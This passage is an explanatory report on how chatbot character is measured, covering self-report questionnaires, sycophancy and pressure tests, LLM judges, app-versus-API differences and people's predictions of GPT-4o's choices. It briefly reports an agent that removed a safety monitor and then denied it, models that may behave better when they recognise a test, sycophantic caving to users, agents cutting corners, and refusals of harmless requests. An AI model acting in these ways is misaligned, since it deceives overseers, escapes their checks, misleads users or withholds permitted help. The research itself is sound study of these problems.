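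Models also give flattering answers. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that as a model answered more items in one conversation, its answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. Apparently the additional items made the personality test easier to recognise. The effect was stronger in more capable models, so better models will not necessarily give less biased answers. People flatter themselves on questionnaires too, but psychologists have spent decades comparing human scores with behaviour and friends' opinions, so they know roughly how far to trust those scores.

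Chatbots' scores also vary with the language of the test. *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an October 2026 Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, describes a Royal Society Open Science study in which researchers in China gave five chatbots a 60-item Big Five test in English and Chinese, 30 times each. ChatGPT-4o's average openness score was 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, a larger gap than chance variation between runs would explain.

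Imperfect translation could explain part of such a gap. In *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025) found weak but significant shifts in GPT-4o's answers across languages and concluded that translation did not account for all of them. They also found that the model produced a different profile for each of five English-speaking countries, drawing on national stereotypes. A model that learned from text by many kinds of people may partly answer as a typical writer of the language in use would. A bilingual user who asked about its character in both languages could get two different replies that both sound sincere.

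### *The Personality Illusion*

A model's questionnaire answers might still predict its behaviour even if they are unstable, so researchers need to compare the two. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did this in three steps in *The Personality Illusion*.

To find out where the self-descriptions come from, they first gave six small open models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals, before and after post-training. Three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions produced 27 ratings for each item. After post-training, the models' answers suggested a coherent and likeable personality. The models typically scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than before on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied less, and their traits correlated much as they do in people,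 with higher conscientiousness accompanying higher self-regulation.

Next they tested 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, on tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk: in a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- Bias: the model paired terms for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with favourable or unfavourable words.
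- Honesty: the model answered factual questions, some of them about invented things, and stated its confidence twice. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared its two statements of confidence.
- Sycophancy: the model gave its view on a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score showed whether it switched sides.

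Research on people predicts how most of the traits should relate to these tasks. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people tend to go along with others. Han and colleagues checked whether each model's scores and behaviour were related in the same way.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would make only about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the scores were probably not pure noise. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction known from people, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A user could not have used the scores to predict whether a model that reported more agreeableness would be more or less sycophantic.

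The largest models matched the human direction more often than the small ones. Counting every link, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched it 82% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, compared with 43% to 50% for the small Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above chance.

In the third step, Han and colleagues used a persona prompt, an instruction to play a character, to make the models agreeable. They then calculated how well reported agreeableness and sycophancy each predicted whether the persona was on. For reported agreeableness, the coefficient (β), which is on a logarithmic scale, was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was on by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The prompt greatly changed how the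 models described themselves but hardly changed how often they gave in to the user.

The result was broadly similar across three ways of writing the prompt. The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so at least one version had some effect on behaviour. A self-regulation persona likewise raised reported self-regulation without reliably changing how the models played the card game.

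Han and colleagues may have tested the Big Five too strictly. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above about 0.20 with any specific act. Han and colleagues also compared runs of the same model to see whether those with higher trait scores showed different behaviour. Much of the variation between runs came from random word choice and small changes of prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to follow a pattern found in differences between people. Users more often want to compare two chatbots than two runs of the same one. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

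### Newer models and narrower questions

Some of the same researchers took up the complaint about broad traits a year later. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models with questions about the specific task ahead. A Big Five item asks whether the model is cautious in general, while the new items asked, for instance, whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, such stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers ran the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones, and got these correlations between what a model had said and what it did:

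| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores again did not predict behaviour, with correlations of 0.07 or less. The narrower questions predicted it much better, but for sycophancy only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the questionnaire works as a weak instruction, so a model that has just been asked to evaluate a way of acting tends to adopt it. In a new conversation, the models described themselves much as before but no longer acted that way.

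The correlation for honesty held up best when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, which suggests that a model's attitude to stating its confidence and the confidence it states may both come from its training. This result depends on a few models, however. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the best performer in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

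The figures for social bias were consistently negative. The more firmly a model declared that it would sort the words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was, so users had reason to treat a declaration of fairness as, if anything, a bad sign. People who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried giving the models detailed personas. This made the self-descriptions more varied and more stable between conversations, but they still did not correspond to behaviour in any model. A chatbot given a vivid character may therefore describe that character well but act much as it would without it.

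### Comparing self-reports with what people see

A chatbot's self-report could fail to match how it behaves in card games and still match the impression it makes in conversation. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-reports match that impression, using 500 chatbots built on GPT-4o, each with its own personality design. The chatbots filled in several personality scales, and 500 people chatted with them and rated the personality they perceived.

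Different scales for the same trait correlated at about 0.85, which is excellent convergent validity. The scales correlated much less with the human partners' ratings, at 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other four traits. The self-reports therefore shared about a third of the variation in perceived agreeableness and between 4% and 11% of the variation in the other traits. The correlation may be higher for agreeableness because almost any chat gives a model a chance to be kind or rude, while few chats test whether it is conscientious.

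Part of the mismatch could be because the partners judged the chatbots from only one conversation. But Zou and colleagues had deliberately made the chatbots differ, which should have made a match easier to find. In their data, a developer who gave a chatbot a personality questionnaire would have learned little about how customers perceived it.

Contreras came closest to comparing different models in ordinary conversation, as users do. The study covered 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier failures might have arisen because human traits do not fit language models, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers fell into five reliable groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

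Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. On the same five qualities, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three LLM judges, language models that score other models' outputs, rated all 2,500. The people and the LLM judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the self-reports and the people's ratings was 0.09.

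Guardedness is the most informative case because people rated it more reliably than any other quality. They saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' self-ratings did not predict those differences (r = −0.14). Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

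Verbosity was the partial exception. Models that reported being wordy tended to seem wordy to readers (r = 0.40), although this figure is uncertain with only 25 models. But the self-reports hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (r = 0.12).

Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. A developer who validated the questionnaire against LLM judges alone could easily have concluded that it worked. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it rests on one uncorrected test.

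The study used only 20 prompts, and individual raters often disagreed. Contreras estimated that, even with this noise, a perfect questionnaire should have produced correlations between 0.55 and 0.78, far above those for four of the five qualities. The result fits *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which lists other studies that compared models' stated values with their decisions, or the morality they endorsed with their moral choices, and describes a persistent gap between what models say and what they do.

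### What a user learns by asking

Suppose the tax user from the earlier example asks her chatbot whether it would tell her if it were guessing, and it says yes. How much she learns depends on how much more often candid chatbots say yes than bluffing ones. If 95 out of 100 candid chatbots and 90 out of 100 bluffing ones would say yes, the answer should raise her estimate of the probability that hers is candid from, say, 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. A "no" would be more informative, because it should lower her estimate from 50% to 5/(5 + 10), or about 33%.

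The numbers are invented, but the problem is real, because post-training raises models' scores on likeable traits and users are most likely to ask about qualities that every developer wants its model to claim. A chatbot's answer is still decent evidence of the character its developer intended. If it describes itself as careful and open about its limits, its developer probably wanted it to give that impression.

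Asking a chatbot to compare itself with its rivals is no better. It may call itself more cautious than they are, but Contreras found no match between claims of this kind and people's ratings. There is more evidence that a model's answers to narrow questions about the task at hand predict its behaviour, especially when the question is about how it states its confidence. But in most of the models Kocielnik and colleagues tested, even these answers stopped predicting behaviour in a new conversation.

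The question may be more useful as a request than as a test. If the tax user asks the chatbot to mark every figure it is unsure of, her request stays in the conversation and can influence later replies. She would need to repeat it in her next chat unless the product stores it, and she would still have to check the unmarked figures.

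## What models do: behavioural tests of character

A model's description of itself is a poor guide to its behaviour, so researchers also test the behaviour directly. The results of these behavioural evaluations are better evidence of character than a questionnaire, but they depend on which situations the researchers choose, who scores the responses and which version of the model is tested.

### One test from start to finish

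The tax user's chatbot twice admitted a mistake when she pointed one out, and she took this for candour. A model that gives in to every objection would have replied in the same way, so she could not tell from these replies whether the chatbot was candid or sycophantic. A researcher could find out by raising false objections.

The researcher first has to turn the trait into something observable. "Candid" is too vague to score, but "keeps a correct figure when the user disputes it" is specific enough. Some teams start from psychologists' questionnaires. Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* begins with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion" and compares the tendencies that models express with those of people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, draws on experts and 26 existing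 benchmarks to define 809 metrics. Each metric pairs an observable behaviour with a label marking it as good or bad for the user.

The researcher then chooses the test situations. For example, a simulated user might dispute every correct reply to a set of 100 tax questions with known answers. The wording of the objection matters a good deal. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two usual parts of an objection, the disagreement itself ("I think you are wrong") and the alternative answer the user proposes. For short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the objection's effect. But the paper also cites an earlier experiment in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers, so a careful test would include objections with and without a proposed answer. It would also include cases where the model's first answer is wrong and the user is right, because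 otherwise a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

The researcher then puts each question to the model several times, in a new conversation each time, and records the model version and settings.

Scoring is hard because many replies neither hold firm nor give in. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) marked the phrases in which models pushed back against a user's false statement and those in which they affirmed it. Some models pushed back, but often indirectly or with mixed signals, especially in realistic settings and when the user seemed to speak with authority. The replies also failed to correct readers' misconceptions, which a scorer who counted any pushback as a success would have missed.

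Human readers can judge such replies, but slowly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, six for each combination of metric and model, and used an LLM to score them.

Finally, the researcher has to check the judge. In ImpactBench, the judge's verdict matched that of most human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some of those matches would have occurred by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

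κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, an agreement rate of 0.833 gives κ = (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.667, the value Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report. At that rate, the judge disagreed with the experts in about one case in six. Random errors mostly make differences between models harder to detect, but a consistent preference for a certain style can change which model ranks first.

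Suppose the tax test shows that the model says it made an error in 90% of the cases where it was wrong and 10% of those where it was right. Its admissions would then be good evidence of real errors, and the user's theory would be well supported. If the second figure were 80%, she could infer almost nothing from an apology about whether the model had been wrong.

### Comparing models trait by trait

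Many traits, such as friendliness, can't be scored against a correct answer, but most people can say which of two replies is friendlier. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit based on such comparisons. They took 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two models' replies, and collected answers from ten models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They paired each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. For each of 40 traits, an LLM judge then chose the reply that showed more of the trait, or reported no difference. They have since applied the toolkit to newer models.

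The score, called strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference. Suppose the judge finds one reply friendlier than the other in 60 of 100 pairs, and the friendlier reply is the tested model's in 45 of those 60. That is 75%, and chance would give 50%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Strength is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the model shows the trait about as much as GPT-4o does.

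This formula gives little weight to rare behaviour. The researchers used it to analyse which of two replies human voters preferred. One reply was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Voters mostly chose the more offensive reply in those pairs (κ = 0.74), but the strength was just 0.005 because such pairs were rare. This weighting is reasonable for describing a model's usual manner, but a user may care more about one serious lapse than about many ordinary replies.

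To check the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs on ten traits without seeing its choices. When the judge and the researchers both considered a trait relevant, they agreed on which reply showed more of it 88% of the time on average, with 95% agreement for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. The two researchers also agreed with each other 88% of the time on which reply showed more of a trait. They agreed much less on whether a trait applied at all, and barely more than chance would predict for politeness (κ = 0.09) and confident statements (κ = 0.10). Even confidence, the trait that users in Rainie's survey most often saw in their chatbots, is therefore hard to label consistently.

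### When two judges disagree

Findeis and colleagues then had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, score the same 4,971 pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| Trait | Model tested | Gemini judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual language | GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Politeness | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| Confident statements | GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| Verbosity | GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.85 |
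| Complimenting the user | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Agreeing with the user's errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For casual language, the gap between judges was 0.60, so GPT-5.1-Chat was either much more casual than GPT-4o or no different, depending on the judge. The judges also disagreed about which model was more polite. They agreed closely about length and compliments, which are easy to see in the text.

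The two judges scored each model on whether it agreed with errors, and their scores never differed by more than 0.02. Every score was close to zero because the prompts seldom contained an error for the model to agree with. The judges had so few examples to disagree about that their agreement is weak evidence that the measure is reliable, and it does not show that the models aren't sycophantic.

Judges may disagree partly because each gives higher scores to models from its own developer. On average this effect was small. Replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. On single traits the difference could reach 0.54. The researchers could not tell whether this was favouritism or a different interpretation of the trait that happened to suit one family's style.

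The two judges agreed more closely on how the models ranked than on their scores. For a typical trait, their rankings correlated at 0.83, not far below the 0.93 that the researchers estimated for a single judge on resampled data. A claim that one chatbot is chattier than another is therefore safer than a claim about how much chattier it is. For a trait such as politeness, a third judge would not necessarily help, because the judges may disagree about what the word means. Two users who disagree about whether Gemini is polite may also be using the word differently.

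### Warmth, sycophancy and confidence

Users easily conflate traits that tests measure separately. AA-PersonalityBench, released in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores warmth and sycophancy separately because a friendly reply can still tell a user that she is wrong. The two traits can also rise together. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models trained to be warmer also became more sycophantic, which a single "niceness" score could not have shown.

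The data from Feedback Forensics also support scoring friendliness and agreement separately. Both judges found GPT-5.3-Chat friendlier in tone than GPT-4o (0.14 and 0.44), but about equally likely to agree with users (−0.01 and 0.04). These were everyday prompts, which give a model few chances to agree with something false. A test that deliberately offers such chances might find a larger difference.

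A model with a confident manner, which a wary user might take for bluffing, can still be good at admitting what it does not know. AA-PersonalityBench places Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the most confident models in manner, but in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the same model has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a separate test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share to which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

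The same suspicion would have been justified one generation earlier. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original version of the test, at 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. It therefore answered roughly 41% of all questions wrongly (88% of the remaining 47%). The test has changed somewhat since then, but probably not enough to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. But a model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not prove wide knowledge.

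Human preferences may help explain why models sound confident. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, Findeis and colleagues found that voters slightly favoured replies with more confident statements (0.10) and slightly disfavoured those that admitted more limits or uncertainty (−0.05). Developers who train on such votes push their models in that direction unless they correct for it.

Models also differ more in some traits than in others. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which used an LLM judge to score 18 models, found that leading models were converging in reasoning ability but still differed in traits such as sycophancy. In ImpactBench, the gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for showing desirable behaviour and 38.6 points for avoiding undesirable behaviour. Almost any current chatbot will seem helpful, but models differ more in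 what they refrain from doing, which users are less likely to notice. The ranking also changed with the weight given to each behaviour, so there is no neutral way to say which model has the best character.

### Pressure over a long conversation

Most of these tests use one question and one reply, but real users argue. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which the user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The University of Arizona's news release about the research, *Study*, notes that one-off exchanges might not reveal such weaknesses.

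The chance that a model will affirm the claim at least once grows over a long argument. If replies were independent, a model that affirmed it 12.3% of the time would do so at least once in 20 replies with a probability of 1 − 0.877²⁰, or about 93%. At a rate of 0.08%, the probability would be under 2%. These are only rough estimates, because replies in a conversation influence each other. But a user who keeps pressing a weak model will probably get it to affirm the claim eventually, and may believe that she has persuaded it. If the model then switches back, neither "it sees my point" nor "it is on my side" describes its behaviour well.

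Other experiments produced much higher rates. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes an audit of five chatbots using more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. When users nudged them, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time. ChatGPT and Grok resisted moderately well, and Claude resisted best.

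*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. The report does not give results for each model, so Illingworth tested three popular chatbots with three false claims about climate change and three kinds of pressure. ChatGPT gave way after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. The test included only 27 conversations, so it is closer to an anecdote than a measurement, but it fits the finding in *Pushback in a Haystack* that models object less clearly to users who seem to have authority.

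The figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and counted different things. The topics probably matter too, because a model's training text contains far more statements that imply a square has four sides than statements about the plot of any one novel. If they do, resistance to pressure depends on how well the model knows the subject as well as on its general character. A user who fails to convince her chatbot that two and two make five has learned little about whether it would defend a correct tax figure.

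### Topics, apps and versions

Sycophancy also varies by topic in ordinary use. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. As quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude may be less likely to disagree where there is no agreed answer, or users may press it harder on those subjects. Either way, users who discuss different topics could disagree about whether Claude is frank or flattering and each be right about their own chats.

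The way a person reaches a model can matter even more. Most people use an app or website, while researchers usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model directly. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, compared the two. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of three statements from 0 to 100. One was accepted evolutionary science and one was a long-refuted theory, and all the models rated these two sensibly. The third began with real concepts from evolutionary biology and drew unsupported ethnonationalist conclusions from them. These are some of the average ratings it received in February 2026:

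| Model | API | App or website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 5.5 on the website, answering 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and 40 and 42 in the others, without giving reasons. This average does not mean that it consistently rejected the claim. Scarso and colleagues interpret the answers as a breakdown rather than a judgement. Three months earlier, the same model had given about the same rating on the website as through the API (71.7 and 74.8).

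Sometimes a model answered through one interface but not the other. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on its website, but rated it 25 every time through the API. Later Claude models that the researchers tested gave ratings.

System prompts, safety filters and software that directs questions to different models could all cause such gaps, but the companies do not publish enough for outsiders to tell which do. The study covered one contentious claim, and the samples were small because the researchers had to collect the website answers by hand. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two routes gave nearly the same result. A benchmark run through an API may therefore describe the app well for one model and badly for another, and users have no easy way to know which applies to them.

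Behaviour can also change over time without announcement. In late October 2025, the ratings Grok 4 gave the same claim on the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they averaged 71.0 and hardly varied, although the company had documented no new version. The API ratings stayed at 24.8 throughout.

Announced versions differ as well. In these results from Feedback Forensics for three successive ChatGPT models, the first number in each cell comes from the Gemini judge and the second from the Claude judge:

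| Trait, compared with GPT-4o | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | 0.26 / 0.43 | −0.18 / −0.17 | 0.14 / 0.44 |
| More verbose | 0.23 / 0.22 | −0.85 / −0.85 | −0.58 / −0.68 |
| Compliments the user | 0.20 / 0.26 | −0.10 / −0.13 | 0.00 / −0.02 |
| Asks the user something at the end | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.16 / 0.21 |

Someone who used ChatGPT throughout could reasonably have felt that it turned cold and terse, then partly recovered. Findeis and colleagues found the ChatGPT family less stable over time than Claude or Gemini, though Gemini's compliments to users dropped abruptly between versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave far more of them than GPT-4o did, and Gemini 3 Pro gave about as many as GPT-4o.

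A single model name can cover versions with different characters. In April 2025, visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that was far more enthusiastic (0.95) and wordier (0.97) than the version Meta released for the public to download.

### From chat to agentic work

In agentic work, a model carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Its actions matter more than its tone here. A user who finds a model considerate in conversation may expect it to be considerate with her files too.

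There is some reason to expect a model's character in chat to carry over to its actions, since the same network produces both and developers try to train values that apply to both. But human raters reward chat replies that they like, while much agentic training rewards finished tasks that software can check. A model could therefore learn to be courteous in chat and to cut corners in agentic tasks. The persona experiments by Han and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that a model's description of itself changes more easily than its choices do.

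Incident reports that OpenAI published in 2026 show that a company can train its chat models to be pleasant and honest and still build agents that seriously misbehave. One agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Such reports cover only the failures that a company noticed and chose to publish, so they do not show how often agents misbehave. They also do not show whether the models involved had done well on chat tests.

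Another kind of evidence comes from watching models for weeks, as observers can in the AI Village, a public project in which models pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes the characters of the 11 models that had taken part by then. The descriptions draw on what the models did as well as how they chatted, but they are one observer's impressions, so they too are attributed character.

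A direct test would measure one trait both in chat and during tasks. For honesty, a researcher could ask 12 models unanswerable questions and count how often each one admits that there is no answer. The researcher could then give the same models impossible tasks, perhaps ones that require a missing file, and count how often their final reports admit the failure. If the models that were more honest in chat were also more honest in their reports, chat would be a useful guide to honesty about tasks. But with only 12 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link.

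### Artificial situations and missing traits

Researchers face a trade-off when they choose test situations. Everyday prompts are realistic but rarely lead a model to misbehave, which is why the Feedback Forensics scores for agreeing with errors were all close to zero. Invented situations produce misbehaviour more often, but they can be unlike anything that happens in real use, such as a user insisting 20 times that a square has five sides. Anthropic's study of real Claude conversations partly avoids the problem, but it relied on the company's own classifier and definition of sycophancy, and outsiders rarely have access to such records.

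Models may also recognise an odd situation as a test. In Salecha's questionnaire study, models gave more flattering answers about themselves as the test apparently became easier to recognise. If the same happens in behavioural tests, models will seem more honest or less sycophantic than they are in ordinary use. Agentic tests have a similar problem when their files, colleagues and emails are obviously fake. Researchers can make the situations more lifelike and check whether the results change, but they cannot be sure that a model has mistaken a test for a real situation.

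The list of traits also limits what a test can find. Findeis and colleagues ran two other tools that discover traits automatically and found several possible gaps in their own list of 40, including completeness and level of detail. Loyalty is not on the list either, although users often feel that a chatbot is on their side. The nearest entries are about agreeing with the user and reinforcing their beliefs, which can work against the user's interests.

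No trait on the list covers the tax user's question either, which is whether her chatbot would warn her about a wrong figure. The closest is admitting limits or uncertainty, but a model that attached a warning to every figure would score highly on that trait and still leave her with no idea which figures to check.

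## How well people predict what a model will do

Researchers can test users' beliefs about a chatbot's character by asking people to predict what a model will do in a particular situation, then comparing the predictions with what it does. In most of these experiments, people predicted badly, often because they expected the model to act like a person.

### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

The most direct comparison comes from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026). In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 Americans online and gave each of them nine economic problems with real payoffs, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Participants then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same problems on behalf of a busy user. They read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its average answer to each problem, earning ten cents for every prediction within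 10% of the actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants did not know that.

These problems come closer to testing character than a knowledge test does, because there is no correct amount to give away or risk. The choice depends on what the person choosing cares about. The table shows seven of the nine problems.

| Problem | People's own choice | People's prediction for the model | GPT-4o's choice |
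|---|---|---|---|
| Give a stranger some of 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 |
| Wager some of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 |
| Wager some of 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 |
| Name the payment in 60 days that is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 |
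| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 |

GPT-4o gave strangers about half its tokens when they could do nothing in return, yet it almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players earn 80 tokens each if both cooperate and 70 each if both defect, but each earns 10 more by defecting, whatever the other does. The model wagered 12% of its tokens in one gamble and 62% in the other, while people wagered 32% and 46%. A user who called the model generous, selfish, timid or bold after seeing only one of these choices would have been wrong about another.

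To score the predictions, He and colleagues used a measure called relative prediction accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

The score measures whether people's average prediction is closer to the model's average choice or to people's own average choice. It is 1 if the prediction matches the model's average exactly, 0 if it matches the human average, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. When people could give away some of 100 tokens, their average prediction was 17.26 tokens from the model's average choice and 4.41 from their own, so the score was 1 − 17.26/(17.26 + 4.41), or about 0.20. That was the highest score in any of the nine problems. The lowest was 0.08, in the guessing game.

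He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, which means expecting a model to choose as the average person would. The evidence is weaker for some problems, because a participant with no idea what the model would do might have guessed 50 in the guessing game or a 50% chance of cooperation, and both guesses are close to the human average. In the 100-token gamble, the score of 0.15 overstates how well participants predicted the model. They expected it to wager a little more than they themselves did, but it wagered far less.

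The giving problems are more convincing because the average person gives well below half. In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict what other people would choose. On average, these participants gave away 20.13 of 100 tokens and predicted that others would give 23.93, which is 3.80 more. In the first experiment, participants predicted that the chatbot would give 4.41 more than they did on average. So people seem to have expected the chatbot to be about as generous as a stranger. This comparison is rough because the two groups differed in age and other ways.

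### Expecting a model to choose as oneself

Participants also disagreed with each other about the chatbot, and their predictions leaned towards their own choices, which He et al. call self-projection. Those who gave more expected it to give more, and the same was true of gambling.

The slope ρ measures self-projection as the average rise in a person's prediction for each extra token in her own choice. A slope of 0 would mean that her prediction did not depend on her own choice, and a slope of 1 would mean that it rose by one token for each extra token she chose. The slopes ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in the giving problem where the stranger received double.

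The two kinds of projection fit into one equation, in which r stands for relative prediction accuracy:

prediction = human average + r × (model's choice − human average) + ρ × (own choice − human average)

In the plain 100-token giving problem, r was 0.20 and ρ was 0.35. The equation predicts that a person who gave 50 tokens would expect the model to give about 40, while a person who gave nothing would expect about 22. GPT-4o gave 49. The first person's prediction is closer, but only because she happened to give about as much as the model did.

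To check whether participants were just repeating their own remembered answers, the researchers asked them to predict the model's choice in a tenth problem they had not faced themselves, which involved giving away some of 200 tokens. Participants' own choices in the other giving problems explained 11% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in the gambles explained less than 4%. This suggests that people attributed their own generosity to the chatbot and did not just copy a number.

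People project their own tastes onto each other as well as onto chatbots. The slopes were about as steep when participants predicted other people's choices, with the chatbot slopes averaging 0.87 times those for people. But the group's average prediction was much closer to the truth for people than for the chatbot.

Experience with AI brought no clear benefit. People who used it at least two days a week projected slightly less than others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who had used text chatbots at all projected slightly more than those who had not. Frequent users and paying subscribers were no better than anyone else at predicting GPT-4o's choices, possibly because people seldom see a chatbot make choices like these in ordinary use. But the experiment compared different people at one time, so individuals may still improve with experience.

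The participants who predicted more accurately may have cheated. The researchers detected 33 people copying text from the study page, and this group's average error was about 15% smaller. Some may have pasted the problems into a chatbot and used its answers. Asking a model to describe what it would do, instead of giving it the actual problem, helps very little. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at only 0.04.

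### Other models and other games

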